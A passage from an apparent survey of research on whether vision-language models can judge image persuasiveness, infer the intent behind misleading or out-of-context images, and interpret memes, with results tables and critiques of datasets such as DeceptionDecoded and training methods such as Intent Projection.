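Step-by-step reasoning had mixed results. The prompt asked the model to list the key objects, compare the image with the message and give a verdict, treating the objects as supporting evidence but not as decisive. GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL improved a little. GPT-5 wrongly called 191 unpersuasive images persuasive, up from 169 in the baseline test, although it ran at medium reasoning effort here and minimal effort in the baseline. Gemma 3 made the same mistake on 338 of the 384 unpersuasive images.

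The wording of the last step may explain some of this. The question was whether the image "effectively expresses or reinforces the message", which is an easier standard to meet than being persuasive. Kim and colleagues had already removed images that didn't convey their intended reason, so "yes" was a reasonable answer for nearly all the images that remained. But Lee and colleagues used a more neutral prompt, and three of their four models were still less accurate when they reasoned before answering.

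Park and Kim also had GPT-5 write a short explanation of how each key object affected persuasiveness, and added it to the prompt. F1 rose by 3 to 4 points for the three weaker models and fell slightly for GPT-5. The weaker models may simply have copied GPT-5's judgement. In another condition, Park and Kim gave GPT-5 the raters' verdict when it wrote the explanations, and its F1 rose from 67.3 to 80.8. This mainly shows that an explanation can reveal the answer. According to the abstract of the workshop version, such explanations "significantly improve" precision and F1. However, the largest gains came from explanations written with access to the raters' verdict.

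In the later version of the study, GPT-5 divided each explanation into passages that described the image, connected it to the message, or drew a conclusion about its persuasiveness. Human checkers accepted 92% of the divisions. Park and Kim then removed one or more of these kinds of passage and asked the models to judge the images again. Removing the connecting passages, alone or together with the descriptive ones, often reduced false alarms the most. The effect varied between models, and some removals also turned correct rejections into false alarms.

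### A weak link or a low bar?

Park and Kim conclude that the models recognise persuasive objects but struggle to link them to "communicative intent". Their results fit this reading, since naming the object didn't help and removing the connecting passages often did. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern, which they call a message-relevance shortcut, in the models' explanations. For the message "Make coffee at home", one model called a picture of a well-equipped kitchen persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, but the raters disagreed. The models tended to overlook evidence that an image wasn't persuasive, such as distracting objects or a picture too weak to make anyone act.

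The removal test is weaker evidence than it seems. The connecting passages are short arguments about whether the image works, and they often overstate its link to the message. Deleting an argument for "yes" from a prompt could reduce "yes" answers even if the model had no particular trouble connecting the image to the message. The test shows which sentences affect a model's answers, but it may not show how the model judges an image without them.

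A loose decision threshold could also produce many false alarms. Suppose a model gives each image an internal score and answers "yes" above some cut-off. It might rank the images well but set the cut-off too low. If the scores of High and Low images form two bell curves of equal width, we can estimate the distance between them from the hit rate $h$ and the false-alarm rate $f$:

$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

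where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. For GPT-5, $d' \approx 2.28 - (-0.15) = 2.43$. With the cut-off halfway between the curves, it would classify about 89% of both High and Low images correctly. The estimate is fragile because it depends on the shape of the curves and on just two misses (with six, it would be about 84%). Even so, a low bar could account for most of GPT-5's false alarms.

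The same calculation gives about 81% for GPT-5-mini, 74% for Gemma 3 and 69% for Qwen2.5-VL. Moving the cut-off for Qwen2.5-VL would still leave many errors. The instruction about people seems to have done little more than move that cut-off. The model gave fewer "yes" answers but became no better at telling the images apart, with $d'$ going from 0.99 to 0.88.

Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that small models' errors come from more than a badly placed cut-off. By this estimate, the best cut-off would bring three of their four models to between 65% and 67% on a balanced test. After training on the raters' verdicts alone, the same models reached between 72% and 75% on messages they hadn't seen in training. Training had made them better at telling the images apart, which changing the cut-off can't do.

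Another possible explanation is that models are biased towards answering "yes". The test can't rule this out, because "yes" always means "persuasive". *VaPR* (2025) found that several VLMs, including Qwen2.5-VL, favoured "yes" on a visual test even when the right answer was "no". But *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025), which tested language models for the human tendency to agree with any assertion, found that they leaned towards "no" in English. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the direction of the bias depends on the model, and calibration can often remove it. A simple check would be to ask whether each image is unpersuasive, since a model biased towards "yes" would then label too many persuasive images unpersuasive.

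A bias towards answering "yes" can't fully explain the problem, though. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to rate from 0 to 10 how well an image reflected a given reason, it avoided low scores even after recognising that the image didn't fit. They addressed this by having it interpret the image before seeing the reason, then compare the two. A detector could use the same method, because a model that has already been given the message may find it in almost any image.

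The models and raters also had different tasks. Raters reported how much an image made them want to do something, while models labeled it as persuasive or not. A picture of someone doing squats can convey the message clearly without making the viewer want to do them. If the models' labels reflected how well an image conveyed its message, some of their false alarms would be reasonable by that standard.

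A low bar and the difference in questions are enough to cast doubt on the idea that GPT-5 can't link evidence to a message. The case for a real weakness is stronger for the small models. But "communicative intent" is a misleading name for that weakness, because the prompt already states the message. The small models seem to be bad at judging whether an audience would respond.

### Persuasiveness without intent

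Someone made or selected every image in this dataset to persuade, so a Low label marks a failed attempt. A perfect score on the test therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell an attempt to persuade from a photograph with no persuasive purpose. The raters' answers measure only how motivated they felt, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may not match what people go on to do.

Raters don't always need to see the message to agree with the label. Park and Kim's new raters first judged each picture without seeing its message, and their answers matched the labels about 80% of the time. Some pictures make their message obvious, but the labels may also partly reflect how striking a picture is in general.

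The 562 clear cases are only 2% of the dataset. For most of the other images, the raters disagreed or gave middling scores, so there is often no single verdict for a model to reproduce. When GPT-4o was given information about each rater's values, its predictions of individual ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the actual ratings. A fine-tuned model reached 0.25.

The task is probably harder with memes than with these images. Memes often rely on text, which Kim and colleagues deliberately limited, and their makers may hide the message, which this test supplies. A moderator could ask a model whether the ferry meme supports "This town should turn new arrivals away", but only after suspecting that this was the point. If the model is biased towards "yes", its agreement would be weak evidence, since it might also agree that the picture supports "Travel by ferry". The opposite error, missing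 the message altogether, also matters when the maker aims to deceive.

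## Inferring what the maker of a misleading image wanted

When an image misleads people, a moderator or reader may want to know whether its maker meant it to, and why. The image itself is often poor evidence, because a propagandist, a careless editor and someone who believes what it implies might all produce the same one. To test whether a model can infer intent, researchers need to know what the maker actually intended, and they have mostly had to rely on other people's guesses.

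### Readers' guesses

In *Edited Media Understanding*, Da, Forbes and colleagues (2020) showed crowd workers about 8,000 edited photographs next to the originals and asked questions including "Why would someone create this edit?" In one photograph, the editor had put a gun in a man's hand, which made him look like a criminal. The workers agreed fairly well when they classified the edits (kappa 0.67). Raters accepted only 40% of the answers from the researchers' model as accurate and nearly always preferred the workers' answers.

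However, the edits came from Reddit contests in which members alter the same photograph and vote for the best result. Whoever added the gun probably wanted to amuse the other members. The workers described what an edit could be for if someone passed it off as news, so a model could match their answers perfectly and still be wrong about what the editor wanted.

Experts also have to guess why a misleading chart was made. *True (VIS) Lies* (Blasilli and Angelini, 2026) studied misleading charts from tweets about COVID-19. A chart whose axis doesn't start at zero exaggerates a trend, but its author may have done this deliberately or by mistake. The study lists nine possible causes, five deliberate (such as selective reporting) and four not (such as lack of skill). Eleven visualisation experts rated how much each cause contributed. They tended to blame lack of skill for design errors and deliberate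 manipulation for faulty reasoning, such as cherry-picking data. None of 16 models, including GPT-5.4, reproduced the experts' whole pattern, even when the prompt listed each chart's errors. But nobody had asked the charts' authors what they intended, so a model that disagreed with the experts wasn't necessarily wrong.

Another approach replaces the missing labels with a rule. *Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios* (2026) assumes that any edited image in a true article is harmless, while one in a false article may be harmful or harmless. This provides a signal for training a classifier, but an image edited to smear its subject would be labeled harmless if the article was true.

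The maker and the poster may also want different things, as with the reposted ferry meme. *Image, Tell me your story!* (Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych, 2024) separates the reason for taking a photograph from the intent of whoever later spreads it with a false claim. In one example, a photograph of a joint exercise by American and Ethiopian soldiers later circulated as a picture of civil war in northern Ethiopia. Fact-checkers could establish that the photograph was originally meant to show the exercise, but that purpose doesn't show what the later poster wanted.

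### Real photographs in false contexts

The Ethiopian photograph is an out-of-context image, an authentic picture whose caption misrepresents what it shows. According to *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026), professional fact-checkers now handle this kind of visual misinformation more than any other. Earlier research on it mostly examined whether the picture and caption belonged together, rather than the intent behind them.

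In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) used software to produce mismatches on a large scale, pairing captions from real news stories with plausible photographs from other stories. Workers who weren't allowed to search the web accepted 96% of the genuine pairs but caught only 35% of the mismatches. No one chose the false pairs to deceive people, so the dataset can't be used to test whether a model understands motives.

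Many such cases cannot be solved by examining the image more closely. As *SAFE-MR* (2026) points out, a photograph of a flood may be genuine even though the caption gives the wrong place and date. *Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) addresses this problem with a system that searches the web, using the photograph to find captions that accompany it elsewhere and the caption to find other pictures of the event. The system then compares the results with the original pair. On the NewsCLIPpings data, it was 84.7% accurate, compared with 66.1% for a classifier that saw only the pair. Workers who saw the search results averaged 81.0% on a sample of 100 pairs, compared with 65.6% for the earlier workers on a different sample.

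Scores on artificial mismatches can overstate a system's ability, though. *NewsCLIPpings* uses published news photographs, so a search often returns the original article, and the system only has to notice the match. *Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple similarity-based method scores 90.0 on this dataset but 53.4, close to chance, on real social media posts. Systems can also find shortcuts in the image or the caption alone. *VERITE* (2023) balanced its images and captions so that neither would give away the answer by itself. *NepOOC-M* (2026) found that text alone was often sufficient in its Nepali-English test, largely because of how the test was built.

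Papadopoulos and colleagues collected their real posts from X and took the labels from Community Notes, in which users add context to posts and rate each other's notes. They left out edited and AI-generated images. One post claimed that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman at an al-Qaeda training camp. Web articles provided two dates that the picture alone could not: the photograph was from 1978, and the woman the post seemed to mean was born in 1982.

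Even with excerpts from such articles, three recent models, which all now have successors, did poorly. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for true and misleading posts) of 61.3, GPT-5.4 Mini 57.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 57.2. Guessing would get about 50. Some of the errors come from the labels. For example, a post joking that a president behind bulletproof glass looked frozen in an ice cube counted as misinformation, although only 7 of 192 raters found the note helpful. On the 120 test posts with the strongest agreement about the note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose to 65.4, but GPT-5.4 Mini hardly improved.

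Outside evidence isn't always available either. In the study by Tonglet and colleagues, Google's image search returned usable pages with earlier copies for only 66% of the photographs known to have them. About half of the articles that Papadopoulos and colleagues retrieved had appeared after the post, so a detector judging the post immediately couldn't have used them.

### Assigning the intent first

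Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through Deception*, tried to solve the labelling problem by choosing an intent first and then generating a news item to match it. Wu and colleagues presented the resulting dataset, DeceptionDecoded, at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They built it in three steps:

1. They selected 2,000 news items, each with a photograph, a caption and an article, spread evenly over ten topics such as elections and disasters. A filter removed captions that were unclear or biased, or that named a person.
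2. GPT-4o played the part of an honest or malicious creator and wrote down an intent. This consisted of a desired influence, with up to three areas from a list of eight (such as "political polarization" or "public health and safety"), and a plan for achieving it.
3. GPT-4o then rewrote the caption to fit the intent, or described a new image for the image generator FLUX.1 to produce. Each news item received a subtle distortion, a significant distortion and an honest version of its caption, and the same three versions of its image.

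This gives six variants per item, or 12,000 in total. Each variant changes only the caption or only the image and keeps the original article as a reference.

One photograph shows people near the wreckage of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 in Ukraine. The original caption begins "Locals place flowers on the edge of the crash site cordon". In the honest version, which paraphrases the original, residents are laying flowers. In the subtle distortion, they gather nearby, "seemingly indifferent" to the crash site. In the significant distortion, they "celebrate near the remains of a downed aircraft".

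To check the labels, three graduate students compared 240 variants with the originals and decided whether each change could mislead readers. Their majority verdict matched the assigned label for 99.2% of the text variants and 89.2% of the image variants, with kappas of 0.877 and 0.703. They disagreed about 36 variants, 32 of which were subtle distortions. One altered caption called a pack of wolves at Yellowstone "dangerous" and placed it near popular hiking trails. Some annotators thought this invented a threat, while others considered it a reasonable inference about a park with many trails.

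### How 14 models did

Each model received the image, caption and reference article for three tasks: detecting whether the creator had intentionally distorted the item, identifying whether the distortion was in the text or the image, and selecting up to three areas that the creator wanted to influence. The table shows results for the first task, with a prompt instructing models to look for inconsistencies. The "honest" columns give the share of honest items that the model correctly classified as honest.

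| Model | Text: subtle | Text: significant | Text: honest | Image: subtle | Image: significant | Image: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.0% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 53.3% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.5% | 94.6% | 78.0% | 56.9% | 74.5% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 90.2% | 90.3% | 50.3% | 71.1% | 81.9% |
| GPT-4o | 70.2% | 93.3% | 86.6% | 51.7% | 69.3% | 78.0% |
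| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49.6% | 82.5% | 94.4% | 28.8% | 42.2% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 45.9% | 95.7% | 21.3% | 35.8% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The better models caught most distorted captions, but they missed nearly half of the subtle image distortions and wrongly flagged at least about a fifth of the undistorted images. The smallest models flagged nothing. All 14 models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer, stronger models may do better.

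The image task was also harder for the models than for the students. The students saw the original photograph next to the new one, while the models had only the original caption and the article, which may not describe the photograph. In one case, the original showed a car on a flooded road in California, and the altered image added smoke and people carrying their belongings. The students disagreed about whether this exaggerated the flood. A model without the original would have even less reason to see people leaving a flooded area as an exaggeration.

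When models detected an image distortion, they sometimes attributed it to the wrong part of the item. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 53.3% of the subtle image distortions but correctly traced only 35.5% to the image. In the remaining cases, it attributed the distortion to the unaltered caption.

Wu and colleagues also tried a prompt about the item's implications, and concluded that a prompt to look for inconsistencies generally works better. Switching from the implication prompt to the inconsistency prompt raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's detection of subtle image distortions from 43.9% to 53.3%, but it also raised false alarms on honest images from 13.6% to 19.7%. The measure $d'$, which uses both rates to estimate how well a model tells distorted images from honest ones, was about 0.94 with either prompt. For OpenAI's o4-mini, it was 0.73 with the implication prompt and 0.70 with the inconsistency prompt.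 On subtle images, the inconsistency prompt therefore seems mainly to have made these models more likely to answer "yes", whether or not the image was distorted.

### Inferring the aim

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best average F1 for inferring the creator's aims, scoring 75.2 on distorted text and 55.1 on distorted images, where it tied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o scored 66.5 and 47.7. These scores partly reflect how well each model detected distortion, because a model that classified a distorted item as honest had to answer "NA" for the aim and got no credit.

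The answers are also easy to predict. GPT-4o had included "psychological and emotional manipulation" among the aims of 94% of the distorted items, and "public health and safety" among those of about half. A program that knew which items were distorted and always gave these two answers would score about 61 on text and 65 on images, if F1 is calculated over all the labels together. The best model beats this by a moderate margin on text but falls short on images, where it also had to find the distortions. These results are weak evidence that the models can work out what a particular creator wanted.

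### What the models rely on

Without the reference article, GPT-4o detected only 21.8% of the subtle text distortions. It detected 63.4% with the caption and article, and 70.2% when the image was added. Most of its success therefore came from comparing two texts. Adding the image made GPT-4o-mini worse, reducing its detection rate from 36.8% to 18.8%. Wu and colleagues suggest that smaller models take agreement between image and caption as a sign of honesty. This fails for the MH17 photograph because people near wreckage could be mourning, indifferent or celebrating, so the picture is compatible with all three captions.

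Writing style also affected detection. The distorted captions are in the neutral tone of professional news. When Wu and colleagues had them rewritten in a sensational style, with phrases such as "shocking blast" instead of "massive explosion", models became better at detecting them. The factual content was supposed to stay the same, so the models were apparently treating polished language, which a competent propagandist can easily produce, as evidence of reliability.

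The researchers then added one of two hints to the prompt. In the trusting hint, they told the model that the item came from reputable outlets and was therefore unlikely to contain intentional distortions. They used the sceptical hint to tell it that the item probably did contain such distortions.

| GPT-4o | No hint | Trusting hint | Sceptical hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted items detected | 71.1% | 29.3% | 87.6% |
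| Honest items passed | 82.3% | 97.4% | 61.1% |
| $d'$ | 1.48 | 1.40 | 1.44 |

It's reasonable to be less suspicious of a reputable source, but an unsupported sentence about the source shouldn't outweigh an article that contradicts the caption. The nearly constant $d'$ suggests that GPT-4o could still tell the items apart about as well as before, and that the hint changed its threshold for answering "yes". Qwen2.5-VL-32B did much worse, passing only 3.4% of honest items with the sceptical hint, down from 95.9%.

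Blasilli and Angelini saw a related effect with a gallery of misleading charts. When the prompt included a statement that a chart was misleading, the larger models in particular gave higher ratings to deliberate deception as a cause. A chart can mislead by accident, so the statement was little evidence that anyone meant to deceive.

### Generated and edited images

Better image generators might make distortions harder to detect. In a pilot with 200 news items, Wu and colleagues compared images from FLUX.1 with images from OpenAI's newer GPT-image-1 and with photographs edited by Google's Nano Banana. GPT-image-1 and Nano Banana complied with nearly all the requests. The table gives the share of subtle distortions that each model detected.

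| Model | Generated by FLUX.1 | Generated by GPT-image-1 | Edited by Nano Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.0% | 66.0% | 48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.5% | 53.5% | 32.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.5% | 47.5% | 22.5% |

The more realistic generated images were easier to detect, probably because they showed the false detail more clearly. In one case, the caption and article described a fire at a powerhouse, but the generated images added a crowd and fireworks. GPT-4o-mini missed the fireworks in the FLUX.1 version but detected them in the sharper one. Edited photographs were harder than images from GPT-image-1 for every model in the pilot. A small edit leaves most of a real photograph unchanged, so there is less to detect. The pilot included only distorted images, so the higher detection rates might have come with more false alarms.

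### What fine-tuning taught

Wu and colleagues also trained two small models on 6,000 items from DeceptionDecoded, tested them on three other misinformation datasets, and reported macro-F1. The last column gives the expected score from a coin flip, calculated from the mix of true and false items in each test.

| Test | LLaVA-1.6-7B, before and after | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, before and after | Coin flip |
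|---|---|---|---|
| MMFakeBench | 44.4 → 52.4 | 28.0 → 58.7 | 48 |
| Fakeddit | 34.6 → 39.4 | 32.7 → 42.0 | 50 |
| FakeNewsNet | 43.7 → 65.2 | 44.9 → 68.6 | 50 |

Training clearly helped on FakeNewsNet, but both models still did worse than random guessing on Fakeddit. The scores before training are very low because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time gets about 33 on a balanced test. Neither model had flagged any of the distorted items in DeceptionDecoded, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer "yes" sometimes.

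Wu and colleagues say their training teaches models to reason about intent, but the training prompt never mentioned intent. The models had to judge whether an image and caption contained misinformation, without a reference article, and were rewarded only for answering "yes" or "no" correctly. The researchers compared the trained models only with their untrained versions, so we can't tell whether training on the same number of ordinary misinformation examples would have worked as well.

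### Do simulated intents resemble real ones?

The intents in DeceptionDecoded are known because GPT-4o wrote them, but they may differ from those of real malicious creators. Wu and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that the items are realistic. Their annotators judged that 98.3% of the text variants and 91.7% of the image variants could plausibly appear in the news or on social media. When shown the assigned aims and plans, the annotators judged between 86% and 94% of the distortions to be consistent with them. Wu and colleagues also say that the mix of aims resembles patterns in earlier studies of misinformation.

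This evidence supports the realism of the items more than the realism of the intents. Almost anything could plausibly appear on social media, so the first question is an easy test. The second check shows that GPT-4o followed its own plan, but not that a real propagandist would have made such a plan or that a reader could have inferred it from the item. The list of aims also omits making money, getting laughs and gaining followers, and one aim it includes, "psychological and emotional manipulation", is as much a method as a goal.

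The filter that removed captions with people's names probably also makes the dataset less realistic. It reduces the risk of harm, but much political misinformation attacks a particular person, as the false claim about the congresswoman did. Real deceivers can also choose a true story that suits them or leave out an inconvenient fact, whereas the simulated ones always had to alter a news item chosen for them.

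Even so, the approach has an advantage over readers' guesses because it fixes the intent before anyone sees the result, so a model can't score well merely by sharing the readers' suspicions. Wu and colleagues could make a stronger case by comparing their simulated plans with documented ones, such as instructions leaked from real influence campaigns.

### Intent or consistency?

DeceptionDecoded has a larger problem that perfectly realistic simulated intents would not fix. Every misleading item in the dataset is deliberate, and every honest one is accurate. A model can therefore score perfectly on "intent detection" by finding contradictions with the reference article, without considering motives. The main prompt encourages this because the question is whether the creator intentionally distorted the item so that its parts disagree with each other or with the article.

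If a tired editor had misread the MH17 photograph and written by mistake that people were celebrating, the caption, image and contradiction would be the same as in the malicious version. No detector given only the item and the article could tell the two apart, and the dataset contains no such mistakes, so it can't test whether models account for this limit. The detection results are better evidence of how well models compare a news item with a trusted source, which is useful but should be called consistency checking, than of how well they infer intent.

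The ferry meme has the opposite problem. A consistency check would pass it despite its hostile purpose, because an accurate article about the families' arrival would contradict neither the photograph nor the caption. With the prompt about implications, the model judges whether the item conveys a biased or manipulated message, which is closer to what a moderator needs here.

Asking about intent may help models detect disinformation even when nobody can verify the answer. In tests on text, *MALicious INTent Dataset and Inoculating LLMs for Enhanced Disinformation Detection* (2026) found that prompts built around malicious intent improved F1 in 14 of 15 comparisons. For instance, GPT-4.1 Mini's score rose from 0.825 to 0.873 with the simplest prompt. The question may lead a model to consider what a text is meant to achieve as well as whether it is true.

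Judging a real person's motive usually takes evidence from outside the post, such as what else the account has published and how its owner responds to a correction. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite research showing that people are much more likely to delete a post on X if a note labels it misleading. Some people who delete a post may have made an honest mistake, and others may only want to avoid embarrassment. Repeating the same false caption after several corrections is much stronger evidence of intent than the image itself.

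## Training models to look past the literal content

When asked what a post means, a model may just describe it, even if the post's purpose is fairly clear. *Beyond the Literal* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cheerful cartoon dog captioned "another great Monday". The poster is complaining about work, but vision-language models often only describe the dog and summarise the caption.

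Prompting a model to reason step by step slightly raises its score for stating a poster's intent, and training raises the score much further. On MemeReaCon, a Reddit dataset that keeps each meme with its post, the open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 16.0 out of 100 on this task, and 19.1 when it reasoned step by step. The score, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, so good answers in different words also score lower.

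### Intent Projection

Zhao and colleagues call their method Intent Projection. It assumes that the picture and the words each have a literal meaning, and that the poster's intent lies in what the combination adds. The model summarises the picture and the text as one vector each, adjusts both with learned weights, and merges them into a third vector, $c$. It then removes the part of $c$ that points in the same directions as the two adjusted summaries:

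$$\hat{h} = (I - P)\,c,$$

where $I$ leaves a vector unchanged and $P$ keeps only the part that lies along those two directions. Suppose that vectors had just three numbers, that the picture's summary pointed along the first and the text's along the second, and that $c$ was $(0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$. The result would be $(0, 0, 0.3)$.

The model receives this result as one extra token before the prompt. This adds a less literal hint, while the model still gets all the usual image and text tokens. The formula doesn't guarantee that the remainder represents intent, so the model has to learn to put something useful there.

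A small classifier adds a second hint about feeling. It chooses among four combinations of surface and real emotion, each positive or negative. The Monday meme is positive on the surface and negative underneath, which a single positive-or-negative label couldn't express. The ferry meme might get the same tag, since it phrases a hostile point as a friendly reminder, but the tag wouldn't show that the families are the target.

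The model writes its own examples for the supervised training. Given a meme, the post's title and the most popular comments, it writes a literal description, reasoning about why the poster paired the picture with the words, and a statement of the intent. Commenters have often understood the joke, so their replies help the model write better examples than it could from the meme alone. The model then learns to produce all three parts without the comments.

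After this stage, the final statement still tends to repeat the description. Zhao and colleagues therefore add reinforcement learning with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same meme, a formula scores each one, and training makes the above-average answers more likely. The formula is

$$R = \text{sim}(\text{final}, \text{reference}) - \lambda_1\,\text{sim}(\text{final}, \text{literal}) + \lambda_2 A + \lambda_3 F,$$

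where "sim" measures how similar two texts are in meaning, $A$ is 1 if the emotion tag is right, and $F$ is 1 if the answer has all three parts. The second term is the penalty for literal answers.

With $\lambda_1 = 0.5$ and invented similarities for the ferry meme, "Families leave a ferry and people should lock their doors" might have a similarity of 0.5 to the reference and 0.8 to the literal description, for a score of $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.1$. "The poster implies that the new arrivals are thieves" might score $0.7 - 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.55$. A wrong answer that avoids the literal content, such as "The poster is sad that summer is over", might score $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.3$, which is higher than the first answer's score. Only the comparison with the reference discourages wrong interpretations like this one, because the penalty applies only to similarity with the literal description.

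The reinforcement learning doesn't adjust the literal description itself. Otherwise the model could reduce the penalty by describing the picture badly.

### Which parts of the method helped

Zhao and colleagues trained three open models, and all three improved on each of six benchmarks of memes and sarcasm. The table shows ROUGE-L scores for the models' statements of the poster's intent, with separate scores for the third of posts whose intent was closest to a literal description and the third whose intent was furthest from one.

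| Model | All posts | Intent close to description | Intent far from description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 16.0 | 22.9 | 9.3 |
| Fine-tuned on three-part answers | 26.7 | 33.0 | 19.9 |
| With reinforcement learning, no literal penalty | 29.5 | 34.9 | 23.8 |
| Full method | 32.8 | 36.5 | 31.6 |
| Gemini, without this training | 44.9 | 51.2 | 38.7 |

(Zhao and colleagues attribute the Gemini score to Gemini 3 Flash in one table and Gemini 2.5 Pro in another. Their full method's scores for the three groups of posts also average 33.8, not 32.8.)

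The literal penalty raised the score by 7.8 points on posts where intent and description differ most, and by 1.6 points where they are close. This is the intended effect, but the researchers grouped the posts with the same kind of similarity measure that they used in the penalty. For another model, InternVL3-8B, the penalty lowered the score on the most literal posts from 39.6 to 39.4.

Zhao and colleagues write that dropping reinforcement learning hurts performance most, by 6.1 points, but their figures show a larger loss of 8.6 points from dropping the three-part answer. Without a literal part, the penalty presumably has nothing to compare the final answer with. Removing the projection that gives the method its name lowers performance by only 1.7 points, and removing the emotion classifier lowers it by 1.9. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit without changing the model's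 internals.

Training a model to avoid literal answers might make it read too much into harmless images, as GPT-5.5 did with metaphors. Zhao and colleagues found that a large penalty makes answers contrary, and that values of $\lambda_1$ between 0.3 and 0.7 work best. On a sarcasm test that includes sincere posts, training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 74.8% to 83.7%, so the model hadn't simply learned to label every post sarcastic. Zhao and colleagues also show two examples in which the trained model doesn't read a hidden meaning into a plain message. None of these results measure how often the model detects persuasion where there is none.

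In another example, a meme rejects "Stable job with benefits" in favour of "Following my passion of collecting vintage spoons". The version without reinforcement learning concluded that the poster preferred the spoons. The full method recognised a self-mocking joke about career indecision, which matches the reference answer. But nothing in the meme shows whether the poster was undecided, so the reference answer is itself a guess, and the model gets credit for matching it.

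### Training on written explanations

Other researchers train models to give a verdict and explain it. *MemeIntel* (Kmainasi, Hasnat and colleagues, 2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, MemeXplain, which adds explanations to the Hateful Memes collection and to ArMeme, a set of 5,725 Arabic memes labelled "propaganda", "not propaganda", "not a meme" or "other". GPT-4o was given each meme with its correct label and wrote a justification of up to 100 words. Human raters gave most sets of explanations an average of at least 4 out of 5, but they rated the English explanations of Arabic memes lower for plausibility (3.81) and faithfulness (3.91).

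Kmainasi and colleagues then compared two ways of training Llama 3.2. One taught the model labels and explanations together. The other taught it labels first and explanations afterwards, because learning both at once can cause conflicting updates to the model's weights. Learning the labels first worked much better. The researchers caution against comparing these results with their separate tests of label-only training, so the study doesn't show whether learning explanations improved the model's labelling.

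A follow-up, *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (Kmainasi, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026), adds written reasoning before the verdict. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning examples. For ArMeme, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout also labelled persuasion techniques, and Gemini 3 Pro merged their labels. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking was first trained on this material with supervision, then with reinforcement learning (GRPO), using 16 answers per meme. The reward depended mostly on the correct label and format, and otherwise on the explanation's similarity to the reference and the length of the explanation and reasoning.

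The table gives accuracy and macro-F1.

| Training | Explains? | Hateful Memes: accuracy | Macro-F1 | ArMeme: accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, labels and explanations together | Yes | 75.9% | 0.745 | 68.2% | 0.257 |
| Llama 3.2, labels first | Yes | 79.9% | 0.792 | 72.1% | 0.536 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, labels only | No | 78.0% | 0.77 | 76.6% | 0.594 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, supervised | Yes | 79.2% | 0.78 | 70.3% | 0.54 |
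| The same, with reinforcement learning | Yes | 82.0% | 0.80 | 72.6% | 0.597 |
| The same, with extra unlabelled memes | Yes | 81.8% | 0.79 | 72.8% | 0.612 |

Labeling every meme in ArMeme "not propaganda" would give an accuracy of 65.8% and a macro-F1 of about 0.20, so Llama had learned little when it was trained on everything together. Reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised training, but its advantage over an ordinary classifier is less clear. The label-only model was four points more accurate on ArMeme, and its macro-F1 was almost the same until the reinforcement learning model was trained on extra memes. The version with the best macro-F1 found only 41.8% of the propaganda memes, or about 115 of 275.

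Models can give worse verdicts when they have to explain first. *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared systems on hateful memes, misogynous memes (MAMI) and memes about LGBTQ+ people (PrideMM). The scores are macro-F1, out of 100.

| System | Hateful Memes | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained, verdict only | 59.8 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| Trained on labels, verdict only | 75.0 | 78.1 | 75.6 |
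| Trained on labels, explains first | 74.5 | 72.8 | 68.3 |
| Ordinary GRPO, explains first | 74.5 | 76.8 | 73.2 |
| ExPO-HM, explains first | 81.1 | 82.3 | 78.7 |
| U-CoT+, one model describes and another decides | 72.4 | 79.9 | 71.4 |

Mei and colleagues suspected that a yes-or-no label gives a model too little information about why a meme is hateful. Human moderators learn from a policy manual, so the researchers gave the model one too. They first trained it to name the kind of attack and the group under attack, and then to give the yes-or-no verdict. Their reward also favoured explanations that left the model confident in a correct verdict, and penalised confident mistakes. The trained model beat the strongest verdict-only system they tested by about one point on each dataset.

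### One model to describe, another to decide

U-CoT+ uses a simpler method. Qwen2-VL-7B describes the meme in text, and Qwen2.5-14B, a language model, classifies the meme from that text alone. The system relies on prompts and performs far better than the untrained vision-language model in the table. On misogynous memes, it also beats the model trained on labels. Qwen2.5-14B is twice as large as Qwen2-VL-7B, which may account for some of the improvement.

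Abaskohi and colleagues' contest system also performed better with GPT-4's descriptions than with the memes' text alone. Another advantage is that a moderator can read the description to see what information the second model received.

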